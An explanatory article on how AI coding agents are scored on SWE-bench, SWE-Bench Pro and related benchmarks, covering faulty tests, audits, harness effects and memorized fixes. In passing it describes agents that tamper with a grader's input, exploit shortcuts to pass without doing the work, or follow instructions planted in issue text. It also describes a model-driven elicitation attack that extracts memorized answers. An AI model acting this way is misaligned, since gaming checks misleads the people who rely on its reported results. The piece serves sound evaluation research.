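# Measuring and red-teaming AI coding agents over time: benchmarks, regression tests and the limits of issue-resolution scores

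## How is a coding agent scored on a real software issue?

An AI coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit and run code over many steps. A user gives it a request, such as to stop a website from accepting usernames that end in a line break. The agent searches the program's files, changes some of them, runs commands to see what happens, and stops when it judges the task done. Developers mostly rank such agents by their issue-resolution score, which is the percentage of real software problems for which the agent's changes pass a set of tests it could not see. Programmers had already fixed all of these problems. The best-known versions of the score come from a family of benchmarks called SWE-bench, short for "software engineering benchmark".

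A repository holds a program's files and the history of every change to them. Many projects keep theirs in public on the website GitHub. An issue is a ticket in which a user or developer reports a bug or asks for a feature. To resolve it, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge into the official code if they approve it. A patch is a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and fails if the result is wrong. Large projects keep thousands of unit tests and run them after each change, because a fix in one place can easily break something in another, which is called a regression.

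A language model only produces text. The harness, which some authors call a "scaffold", is the software that turns that text into action. It supplies the standing instructions and the tools, runs the commands that the model writes, feeds the output back, removes parts of the record when it gets too long, and calls the model again. A harness can be simple. The SWE-bench website lists one called mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of Python and reached 65% on one of the benchmarks below in July 2025.

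### From a merged pull request to a graded task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which takes test problems from a project's history so that nobody has to write them. When a maintainer merges a pull request that fixes an issue and adds tests for the fix, the history contains a description of the problem, the code before the fix, one solution that experts accepted, and tests that can check other solutions.

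Most pull requests are unsuitable for this, though. Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. For each of these, they installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, then applied the rest of the pull request and ran the same tests again. They kept a candidate only if everything installed and at least one test went from failing to passing. They also removed candidates whose tests failed on the old code because of a missing name, since an agent is unlikely to guess what a programmer called a new function. That left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty of the original pull requests.

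Running the tests before and after the human fix sorts them into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the fix, so they check whether the issue is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times, so they check that nothing else broke. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The reference patch is the human fix without its test files.

Grading an attempt then goes as follows.

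1. The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the new tests nor the reference patch.
2. The agent works until it stops, and its edits become a patch.
3. The grader restores the old code, installs it, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. If the patch will not apply, the grader tries once to repair its formatting. If that fails too, the attempt scores zero.
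4. The grader runs the tests and reads from the log which ones passed.
5. The task counts as resolved if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passed. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 older tests scores zero, the same as a patch that does nothing. The agent's overall score is the fraction of tasks it resolves.

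A score based on one attempt per task is a slightly noisy estimate, because an agent can resolve a task on one try and fail it on the next. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, write the score it estimates as y(f) = (1/M) Σ E[s(f(t))], where f is the system, M is the number of tasks, t runs over the tasks, f(t) is the record of an attempt, s is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and E is the average over repeated attempts.

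### Usernames that end in a newline

The task with the label django-11099 is small enough to follow from start to finish. Django is a framework for building websites in Python, and one of its jobs is to check that a new username contains only permitted characters. Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, reported a hole in that check. Django had two validators, one for unaccented letters and one for letters of any alphabet, and both compared the username with this pattern:

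`^[\w.@+-]+$`

This is a regular expression, a compact description of a set of strings. The `^` marks the start, and the square brackets allow a letter, digit, underscore, `.`, `@`, `+` or `-`. The `+` after the brackets means "one or more of these", and the `$` marks the end. In Python, `$` also matches just before a newline at the very end of the string, so "joe" followed by an invisible line break counts as a valid name. Grosse proposed using `\A` and `\Z` for the two ends, which rejects such names. A reviewer then confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and put the `^` back, so Django's current code differs from the original only in having `\Z` instead of `$`. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) prints the full reference patch, which makes that change on two lines of one file.

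In an older release of Django, *test_validators.py* has a list of good usernames for each validator, such as "joe" and "jean-marc", and a list of bad ones, such as "o'connell". The test runs the validator on every name and requires an error for each bad one. The version with the fix adds "trailingnewline", followed by a newline, to each list of bad names. The old code accepts that name, so the test fails. With `\Z` in place, the validator raises an error and the test passes. The same file also contains unrelated tests of the password rules, and a patch that made those tests fail would be a code regression.

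An agent's patch can differ from the human one and still pass. In a run that Johnson and Helm summarise, the agent found the right file, changed both patterns to the `\A…\Z` form that Grosse had suggested, and wrote a small check of its own, but did not run Django's test suite. Its patterns differ from those in the reference patch by one anchor, but the validators behave the same, and these tests measure only behaviour. A patch that repaired only one of the two validators would score zero. So would a patch that rejected every username, because the same tests also check that "joe" and "glenn" produce no error.

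### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

The first systems tested on these tasks were hardly agents, since each model had to write the whole patch in one go. Jimenez and colleagues gave the model the issue and the files found by a keyword search. The repositories averaged 438,000 lines of code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

Scores rose quickly with harnesses that let a model explore a repository and run code, and by August 2024 the top agents reached 20%. By then it was also clear that some tasks were nearly impossible regardless of skill, for example because their tests required details the issue never mentioned. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers rating each task on how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. One serious objection from one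 reviewer was enough to remove a task, and the screening removed 68.3% of them. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI kept as many of the longer ones as it could and drew the rest at random to form a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set with the best open-source harness that OpenAI tried, up from 16% on the original benchmark. Part of the gain may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

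Most tasks in Verified are still short. The reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, counted 161 that, like the Django task, require changing only one or two lines. Their replacement benchmark, from the data company Scale AI, left out small edits. Its reference patches change an average of 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. One public task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open library, the Internet Archive's catalogue, and to handle records that have no author or match several books.

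For each Pro task, Deng and colleagues also give the agent a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the exact names of the functions and classes to create. This makes the grading fairer, but it also means the agent works from a specification, while the Django agent had only a user's complaint.

For the latest version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), Dan, Da and colleagues reviewed the 731 public tasks, made task-specific repairs to 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. They also tightened the grading. While the agent works, its only network access is to the model that drives it. The grader then applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and its installed software, so changes the agent made elsewhere on its machine do not count. Each task has a 50-minute limit. To check the grading, Dan and colleagues confirmed that the reference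 patch passes and an empty patch fails on every one of the 642 tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Repositories | Best score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 12, Python | 1.96% (Claude 2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 12, Python | 33.2% (GPT-4o) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | September 2025 | 731 | 11, in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
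| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | October 2026 | 642 | the same 11 | 99.4% (Claude Opus 5) |

The best scores rose quickly on each version until there was little room left to improve. On Verified, the record was 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and rose to 80.9% over the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended Pro instead. On Pro's public set, the record rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In that audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because it judged about 30% of the tasks broken. On V2, Claude Opus 5 fails four of the 642 tasks.

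These figures can't be read as a single trend. The increase from 80.3% to 99.4% is due partly to better models and partly to repaired tasks. Even the 23.3% and 80.3% scores, which cover the same 731 tasks, may not be directly comparable, because Deng and colleagues ran every model in the same harness, while developers often report results from their own.

### Whose score is it?

Harnesses can matter a great deal. In 2024 OpenAI pointed to GPT-4's results on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original. They ran from 2.7% in an early harness that only retrieved files to 28.3% in a more capable one. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* has a more recent comparison from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano on Pro, once in a bare terminal harness called Terminus-2 and once in Codex, OpenAI's own harness:

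| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

The large model leads the small one by 13 points in the terminal harness but by under 3 in Codex, so the measured gap depends on software that is not part of either model. A developer's own harness does not always produce the higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported.

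The harness's effect looks smaller for the strongest recent models. Dan and colleagues ran three models with publicly available weights in three harnesses each. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points, while those for Inkling, the weakest of the three, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Perhaps a good model can work well with poor tools, but scores near 97% also have little room to rise.

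Another setting, usually called reasoning effort, governs how much a model thinks before it acts. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on V2 at the effort level "xhigh" in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code. Claude Fable 5.1, listed directly below it, scored 99.1% at "high", so the two results differ in effort as well as in model. Dan and colleagues report every result for a "system", meaning a model, an effort setting and a harness together, and this is the sensible way to read any issue-resolution score. Even then, the details of a run can change while the names stay the same. Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* page tracks scores over time on 484 of the 500 tasks, reports that it substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so a jump in its figures around that date could have come from the upgrade.

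### What a high score tempts people to conclude

When an agent is reported to have resolved 99.4% of its tasks, its code passed certain tests on those tasks, though readers will naturally assume that it solved the issues. For django-11099, passing the tests is close to solving the issue, because the complaint was about newlines and the tests try a newline on both validators. For the Google Books task, the tests could miss far more, and there are more ways to write a good solution that they would reject.

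A benchmark score also doesn't show that the agent will solve the next issue somebody files, because the tasks are old, public and heavily filtered, and the fixes may have been in a model's training data. Scores on private code were lower from the beginning. Deng and colleagues tested the same models on 276 tasks from startups' private repositories. GPT-5 fell from 23.3% on the public tasks to 14.9% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. The public scores overstated how well these models would do on the private code, though the drop may not be due to unfamiliarity, because the private code may be harder.

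The score is weakest as evidence that the agent is fit for production, meaning that a company can let it change software that people depend on. In a company, nobody has already written hidden tests for each new request, and requests rarely come with a list of requirements and the right function names. The score also doesn't measure how the agent behaved while producing its patch. An agent could pass every test even if it deleted a colleague's files or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in the issue text.

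## Do the tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones?

A benchmark task grades fairly if every patch that satisfies the instructions passes and every other patch fails. Dan and colleagues use this as their definition of a valid task, and many tasks don't meet it. Tests sometimes reject a correct patch, for example because they call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue. They also accept wrong patches, usually because they never try the input on which the patch goes wrong. Both errors are unsurprising, because the programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's patches.

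### What grading errors do to a score

Let t be an agent's true rate, the share of tasks for which its patch is correct. Let r be the false-rejection rate, the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and let a be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong patches that they accept. The agent gets credit for the correct patches that the tests don't reject and for the wrong ones that they miss:

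observed score = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a

Suppose the tests reject 10% of correct patches (r) and accept 15% of wrong ones (a). If an agent's true rate is 80%, correct patches add 72 points to its score (0.80 × 0.90) and wrong ones add 3 (0.20 × 0.15), for a total of 75%. An agent with a true rate of 95% scores 86.25%. The 15-point gap between their true rates becomes an 11.25-point gap between their scores. More generally, these errors multiply the gap between any two agents by 1 − r − a, which is 0.75 here.

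| True rate | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 75% |
| 95% | 86.25% |
| 100% | 90% |

At a true rate of 60%, the two errors cancel. Below that rate the score is too high, and above it the score is too low. False acceptances therefore distorted scores most when agents were weak, and false rejections matter more as agents improve. A perfect agent would score only 90%, which its developers could easily mistake for a limit of the model.

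The formula treats r and a as fixed, but the errors cluster in particular tasks and depend on how an agent writes its patches. An agent that makes broad changes, for instance, has more chances to break something the tests don't cover.

### Correct fixes that fail

By February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had nearly stopped rising, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were at fault for the remaining failures. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable person. All of these tasks had passed the screening by three developers in 2024.

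In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the human fix that the issue didn't call for. One of these is pylint-4551. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. The issue was a request for pyreverse to read type hints, so that a parameter declared as a string appears as a string in the diagram. The programmer who fixed it put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function at the top. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks with missing names when they built SWE-bench, but their filter missed this one.

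In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue never described. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers x for which xⁿ leaves the same remainder as a given number when divided by p. The issue in sympy-18199 is that the function misses x = 0 when the given number is a multiple of p. The pull request that fixed this also closed two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only this one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but still failed the tests. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

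The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified, so they don't show that most of the benchmark is flawed. They also come from the part of it where such flaws were most likely. o3 consistently solved the 362 tasks outside that part, so their tests can't have been rejecting many of its correct patches. A study that draws issues at random, or looks at issues that agents usually solve, should find far fewer valid patches rejected than OpenAI did. That would not contradict OpenAI's result, because OpenAI examined tasks that o3 did not consistently solve.

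Starting from failures can also miss tasks whose tests are too weak, because o3 would tend to pass them even with a wrong patch, and they would then never reach the reviewers.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In its July 2026 audit of Pro, OpenAI ran an automated filter over all 731 public tasks. The filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Codex-based agents then investigated each flagged task several times, using the repository to run tests and find out why attempts had failed. A researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the instructions, tests and reference patch before seeing the automated analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to retract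 its recommendation lies between these two figures.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four groups. Some tests were overly strict, as in the pylint task. Some prompts left out requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed the agent towards the wrong behaviour. The last group is low-coverage tests, which check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. The two reviews differed most on this group. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the automated review. Weak tests are probably harder to notice because nothing visibly fails, and the initial filter may have missed some too.

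It is unclear how a model could score 80.3%, passing 587 tasks and failing 144, if about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the automated process judged broken, or at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

An 80% score on this set was achievable mostly because a broken task can often still be passed. Low-coverage tests make a task easier. Overly strict tests reject only patches that differ from the human fix in a detail the tests require, and an agent can match that detail by following the conventions of the surrounding code or by making a lucky guess. A model may also have seen the human fix in training or looked it up. Some tasks may not have been broken, since the reviewers had to judge what an agent could reasonably infer. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check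 the results of their own audits of Pro, the engineers rejected the reported problems in 45 tasks. An 80% score therefore mixed skill with lenient tests and good guesses in unknown proportions.

Counting broken tasks doesn't give values for r and a, because those are shares of patches. In May 2026, the company Datacurve reported 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for Pro's verdicts on individual patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations try each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem.

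VentureBeat reports that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, which would make r 24%. A perfect agent would then average 76%, but a real model scored 80.3% on the full set. The figures may instead be shares of all verdicts, which would remove the conflict. It's also possible that the 30 tasks were unusually bad, or that the judging model accepted too many patches that had failed.

Datacurve also had an interest in the result, since it released the figures while introducing DeepSWE, a rival benchmark. The same kind of check found error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Lower rates are plausible because, according to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's 113 tasks are written from scratch and its hand-written tests check observable behaviour. OpenAI's audit supports the general finding that Pro's tests rejected many correct patches, but Datacurve's check, which used 30 tasks and a model as judge,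 is weak evidence for the exact rates. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has still replaced Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices.

### Wrong fixes that pass

For *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues manually checked the patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, that had passed the tests, and found that some were wrong. Later researchers automated much of the search for wrong patches that pass.

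Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied three agents that had resolved between 53% and 62% of Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the program without failing any graded test. When they ran each project's whole test suite, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches failed a test that the reference patch passed. These failures alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points. In django-13279, an agent restored an older format for encoding users' session data. Its patch passed the graded tests but failed a test in another file, because Django's existing function for decoding that format could no longer read the result.

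A patch can also be wrong in a way that no existing test detects. Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff for such patches.

1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed.
2. It gives a language model both patches, one of those functions and examples of how the tests call it. The model has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
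3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least once.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. One of these patches addressed a SymPy issue in which creating a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was off produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The human fix corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. Both remove the reported error and pass the hidden tests, but the agent's patch also lets SymPy accept a point that has an imaginary coordinate.

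Divergent patches aren't always wrong, though. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of them by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the correct behaviour was. For example, one patch lets users save a chart to a file, but the reloaded chart has lost its link to the part of the program that draws it. The human fix keeps the link, but the issue didn't say whether a fix had to.

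If the sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were certainly wrong, and they inflated the three agents' scores by about six points. The share would rise to roughly 31% if every undecidable patch were wrong too. The true figure in that range depends less on the code than on how much an agent should infer from a vague request. For example, the tests didn't cover the reloaded chart, though a maintainer would probably have had an opinion about it.

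These results also give a rough value for a, the share of wrong patches that the tests accept, which is different from the share of accepted patches that are wrong. On average, the three agents failed 41.5% of the tasks, and about 6.4% of all tasks counted as resolved despite a wrong patch. If every failed patch was wrong, the agents wrote wrong patches for 47.9% of the tasks, and the tests accepted 13% of those patches, close to the 15% in the example above. If the tests rejected some correct patches, the agents wrote fewer wrong ones and a is higher.

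In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at many more agents, 45 on Verified and 44 on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task, ran these on the reference patch and on the agents' passing patches, and reviewed by hand any case where the results differed. They found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in Verified, and 36 across both benchmarks. On those 26 tasks, 15.7% of the patches that had passed were wrong. This figure covers only tasks with known gaps, so it isn't an error rate for passing patches in general.

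One of the gaps was in a task from Seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The fix had to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its x and y data. The original test uses data with missing values in both. IBM's agent removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two lists then differed in length. That passes the original test, but the function fails when a value is missing from x alone.

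Yu and colleagues also found a fault in how SWE-bench's grader reads test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the grader could record a comment as the name of a test, such as "Regression for #9362" in one Django task. Such errors affected the lists of graded tests for 271 of Verified's 500 tasks. Most did not change the results, but correcting them exposed another 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

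Together, the two corrections changed the ranks of 11 of the 45 agents on Verified. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of another agent, devlo, with 54.2%. The corrections rejected seven of Amazon's accepted patches and three of devlo's, which left them tied at 53.6%. So the false-acceptance rate differs enough between agents to affect their ranking when scores are close.

The top ten agents lost between 0.6 and 1.4 points, far less than the six points that Wang and colleagues estimated, probably because the methods differed. Yu and colleagues' generator worked from the issue and the existing tests, without seeing the patch it was testing. PatchDiff compared the two patches and aimed its tests at their differences, and Wang and colleagues also ran the full test suites. The smaller figure is better read as a measure of the errors that a general search finds than of all the errors that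 exist.

The agents in both studies failed close to half of Verified or more, so it's hard to say how far the results apply to agents that pass nearly everything. Better agents write fewer wrong patches, but their remaining mistakes may be mostly subtle, and tests would then miss a larger share of them.

### How Scale AI repaired Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is the most thorough attempt so far to remove these errors from a benchmark. Dan and colleagues combined two audits. In one, a language model, without running anything, compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and a person reviewed what it flagged. In the other, four agent setups attempted every task, and a language model read the failed runs to decide whether the agent or the task caused the failure. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags, and a final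 review went over the whole set again.

The table shows what they changed, with each task counted once under its main defect.

| Defect | Effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | Rejects correct patches | 119 | 22 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | Rejects correct patches | 10 | 5 |
| The grading software or the task's environment is faulty | Rejects correct patches | 228 | 19 |
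| The instructions give away the solution | Makes the task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little, or check incidental details | Mostly accepts wrong patches | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| Total | | 391 | 89 |

A task from vuls, a program that scans computers for vulnerable software, had a requirement that was missing from its instructions. The agent had to list the applications on a Mac, using the name of an application's folder if it couldn't read the proper name. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the human fix removed the ".app" ending. No agent setup had solved the task with the original instructions. Once the instructions included the requirement to remove the ending, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

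One task from webclients could not be repaired because its instructions specified that a function takes one type of object, while the test passed it another. An instruction for the email program Tutanota revealed too much by telling the agent which block of code to edit. The repaired version describes only which error the program should raise. A task from flipt had weak tests. It asked for a cache, which stores data for faster access, but tested only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed.

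The environment defects were often mundane. For 16 of the discarded tasks, the list of fail-to-pass tests included a whole file, so a correct patch failed if any unrelated test in the file was unreliable. A test for the program teleport needed software that was missing from the machine, so it was skipped, and the grader counted the skip as a failure.

The share of tasks found to be broken depends heavily on what reviewers count as broken and how hard they look. The repaired and discarded tasks together make up 480 of the 731, or 66%, compared with OpenAI's 30%. But for 223 of the 480, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to run the tests of one package instead of those of the whole repository. Some of these changes mattered, because running every test had exhausted the machine's memory or time in some runs, but they don't all mean that solutions had been graded wrongly.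 Without these 223 tasks, the count falls to 257, or 35%, close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers found. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair that started from public reports of faults, refined only 102 tasks.

When Dan and colleagues repaired the text, their rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch achieves it. They discarded a task if a test depended on how the programmer wrote the code, because explaining the requirement would have given the answer away.

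They then checked each revised instruction by blind re-implementation, in which an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This checks directly for false rejections, which reading the task can't do, because someone who knows the reference patch easily overlooks what the text leaves out. However, one successful solution doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass, and the check isn't designed to find wrong patches that pass.

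Dan and colleagues analysed 27 instruction repairs, 18 of which were for tasks that every earlier setup had failed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those tasks. Much of Pro's apparent difficulty came from information missing from the instructions.

The scores on V2 are evidence that the tests now rarely reject correct patches. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% with only four failures, so the tests rejected at most four correct patches in that run. The score doesn't show how many wrong patches the tests accepted, because a wrong patch that they can't detect still counts as a pass. Dan and colleagues removed 33 tasks with inadequate tests, but the engineers wrote no new tests apart from one added check. They also don't report searching the patches that passed for wrong ones, as PatchDiff does.

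### Defects that only strong agents reach

The history of CORE-Bench offers an explanation for why developers keep finding serious faults in benchmarks that experts have already screened. Its tasks are different from issue fixes. The agent receives the code and data of a scientific paper, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results. On the hardest version, the agent gets no instructions beyond the paper's README file. The best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark was new.

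*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, published in December 2025 by the researchers who maintain the benchmark's leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in their own harness. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, ran it in Claude Code, where it scored 78%, and also pointed out grading errors. The researchers checked the disputed answers by hand, marked eight more tasks correct and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, leaving only two failed tasks.

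The faults had been there from the start. To allow for small variations, the benchmark accepted any answer within a range predicted from three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range shrank to that number, and a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. Almost nobody noticed at first, because most agents failed before they produced an answer that could be wrongly rejected. They often couldn't install compatible versions of the software that a paper needed.

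In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed the transcripts of strong agents, using a language model to flag suspicious runs and checking those by hand. Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 allowed a shortcut, including four that had both problems. In one task with an error, the question asked for the highest value on a chart, but the answer key held the lowest. In one task with a shortcut, the question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot. An agent could guess the label without reproducing anything, because the plotting software assigns colours in a fixed order. Stronger agents exposed both kinds of problem by reaching correct answers that the grader rejected and by finding ways to answer correctly without doing the work.

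On Pro, too, the audit that used failed runs flagged 39 tasks that the audit of the written materials had missed. One fault affected patches that were more complete than the grader allowed for. A task in flipt asks for a change to the program's settings, and a correct patch should also update an example settings file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to that file, and the old grader couldn't apply it on top of the agent's version, so the attempt failed before the tests could check the patch. This problem caused 44 failed runs by Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, but it wouldn't have affected an agent that left the example file unchanged.

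Reviewers therefore can't find every fault in a benchmark before release, however careful they are. Nadgir and colleagues plan to update their corrected version as new faults appear. But each correction changes what a score means, so comparing a new agent with one from two years earlier on repaired tasks requires running the old agent again, or at least regrading its original patches.

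## How much of a score comes from remembering or looking up the answer?

Even when the tests are accurate for every patch, an agent can pass without working out the fix. The issues come from public projects, where the human fixes are also public. An agent may remember a fix from the model's training data (contamination), or retrieve it during the test from the web or its own copy of the repository. It may also tamper with the grader's input so that an inadequate patch passes. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) accepts a pass as evidence of capability only if the solution doesn't depend on exposure to the answer before or during the task.

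Sometimes an agent doesn't have to look up the solution because the issue text or its comments already give it. This was true of 32.67% of the passing patches that Aleithan and colleagues examined in 2024.

### What models remember

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check whether it includes a benchmark. StarCoder, an open model, is an exception. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) reports that researchers who searched StarCoder's training data found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in it. When the training data is secret, the evidence has to come from what the model can reproduce from memory.

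OpenAI automated that search in February 2026. For each task in Verified, it gave GPT-5 the label, the description, the reference patch and the tests, and told it to get another model to reveal details of the task. The target models were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could reword its questions, change the target's system prompt or write the opening words of the target's answer. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new, task-specific information the target had revealed. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second judge checked whether its hints had given too much away in the strongest cases.

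All three target models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. Given only the label django-11099, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new username pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had deleted. Given part of an issue's title, GPT-5.2 recalled two lines that make Django stop early when a login has no username or password. But it put them before the point where Django checks whether the username arrived under another name, such as "email", so its patch would reject some valid logins.

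OpenAI had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", which are later versions of Django than the one it was working on. Memory is especially useful on tasks like this, because overly strict tests reject correct patches that don't match the human fix. If memory explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score on Verified. The effect could be smaller, because some passes may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because GPT-5.2 may also have remembered fixes for fair tasks, where nobody would notice.

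### Naming the file without seeing the code

An agent normally has to search a repository to find the file that needs fixing. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models to name a file that needed fixing, given only the project's name and the issue text. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in Verified. It scored 69% on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, 59% on mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 55% on issues from other popular projects such as NumPy and PyTorch. On issues that don't mention the file, o3 still scored 70% in Verified and 50% in the newer set.

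A model with only general familiarity with these projects should score about the same on their old and new issues. Part of the difference may have causes other than memorization, though. OpenAI had screened Verified for clear descriptions, which could account for the drop from 76% to 69%. The newer issues may also involve files that didn't exist when OpenAI trained o3.

Prathifkumar and colleagues set a harder version of this test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to name every file that the human fix changed. They compared Verified with 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and with two monthly batches from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new issues. These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

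| Information given | Files it had to name | Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | All | 63.2% | 12% | 19.3% | 8% |
| Issue only | At least one | 71% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 30% |
| Issue and list of files | All | 73% | 17.6% | 44.0% | 22% |
| Issue and list of files | At least one | 82.4% | 59.8% | 81.7% | 70% |

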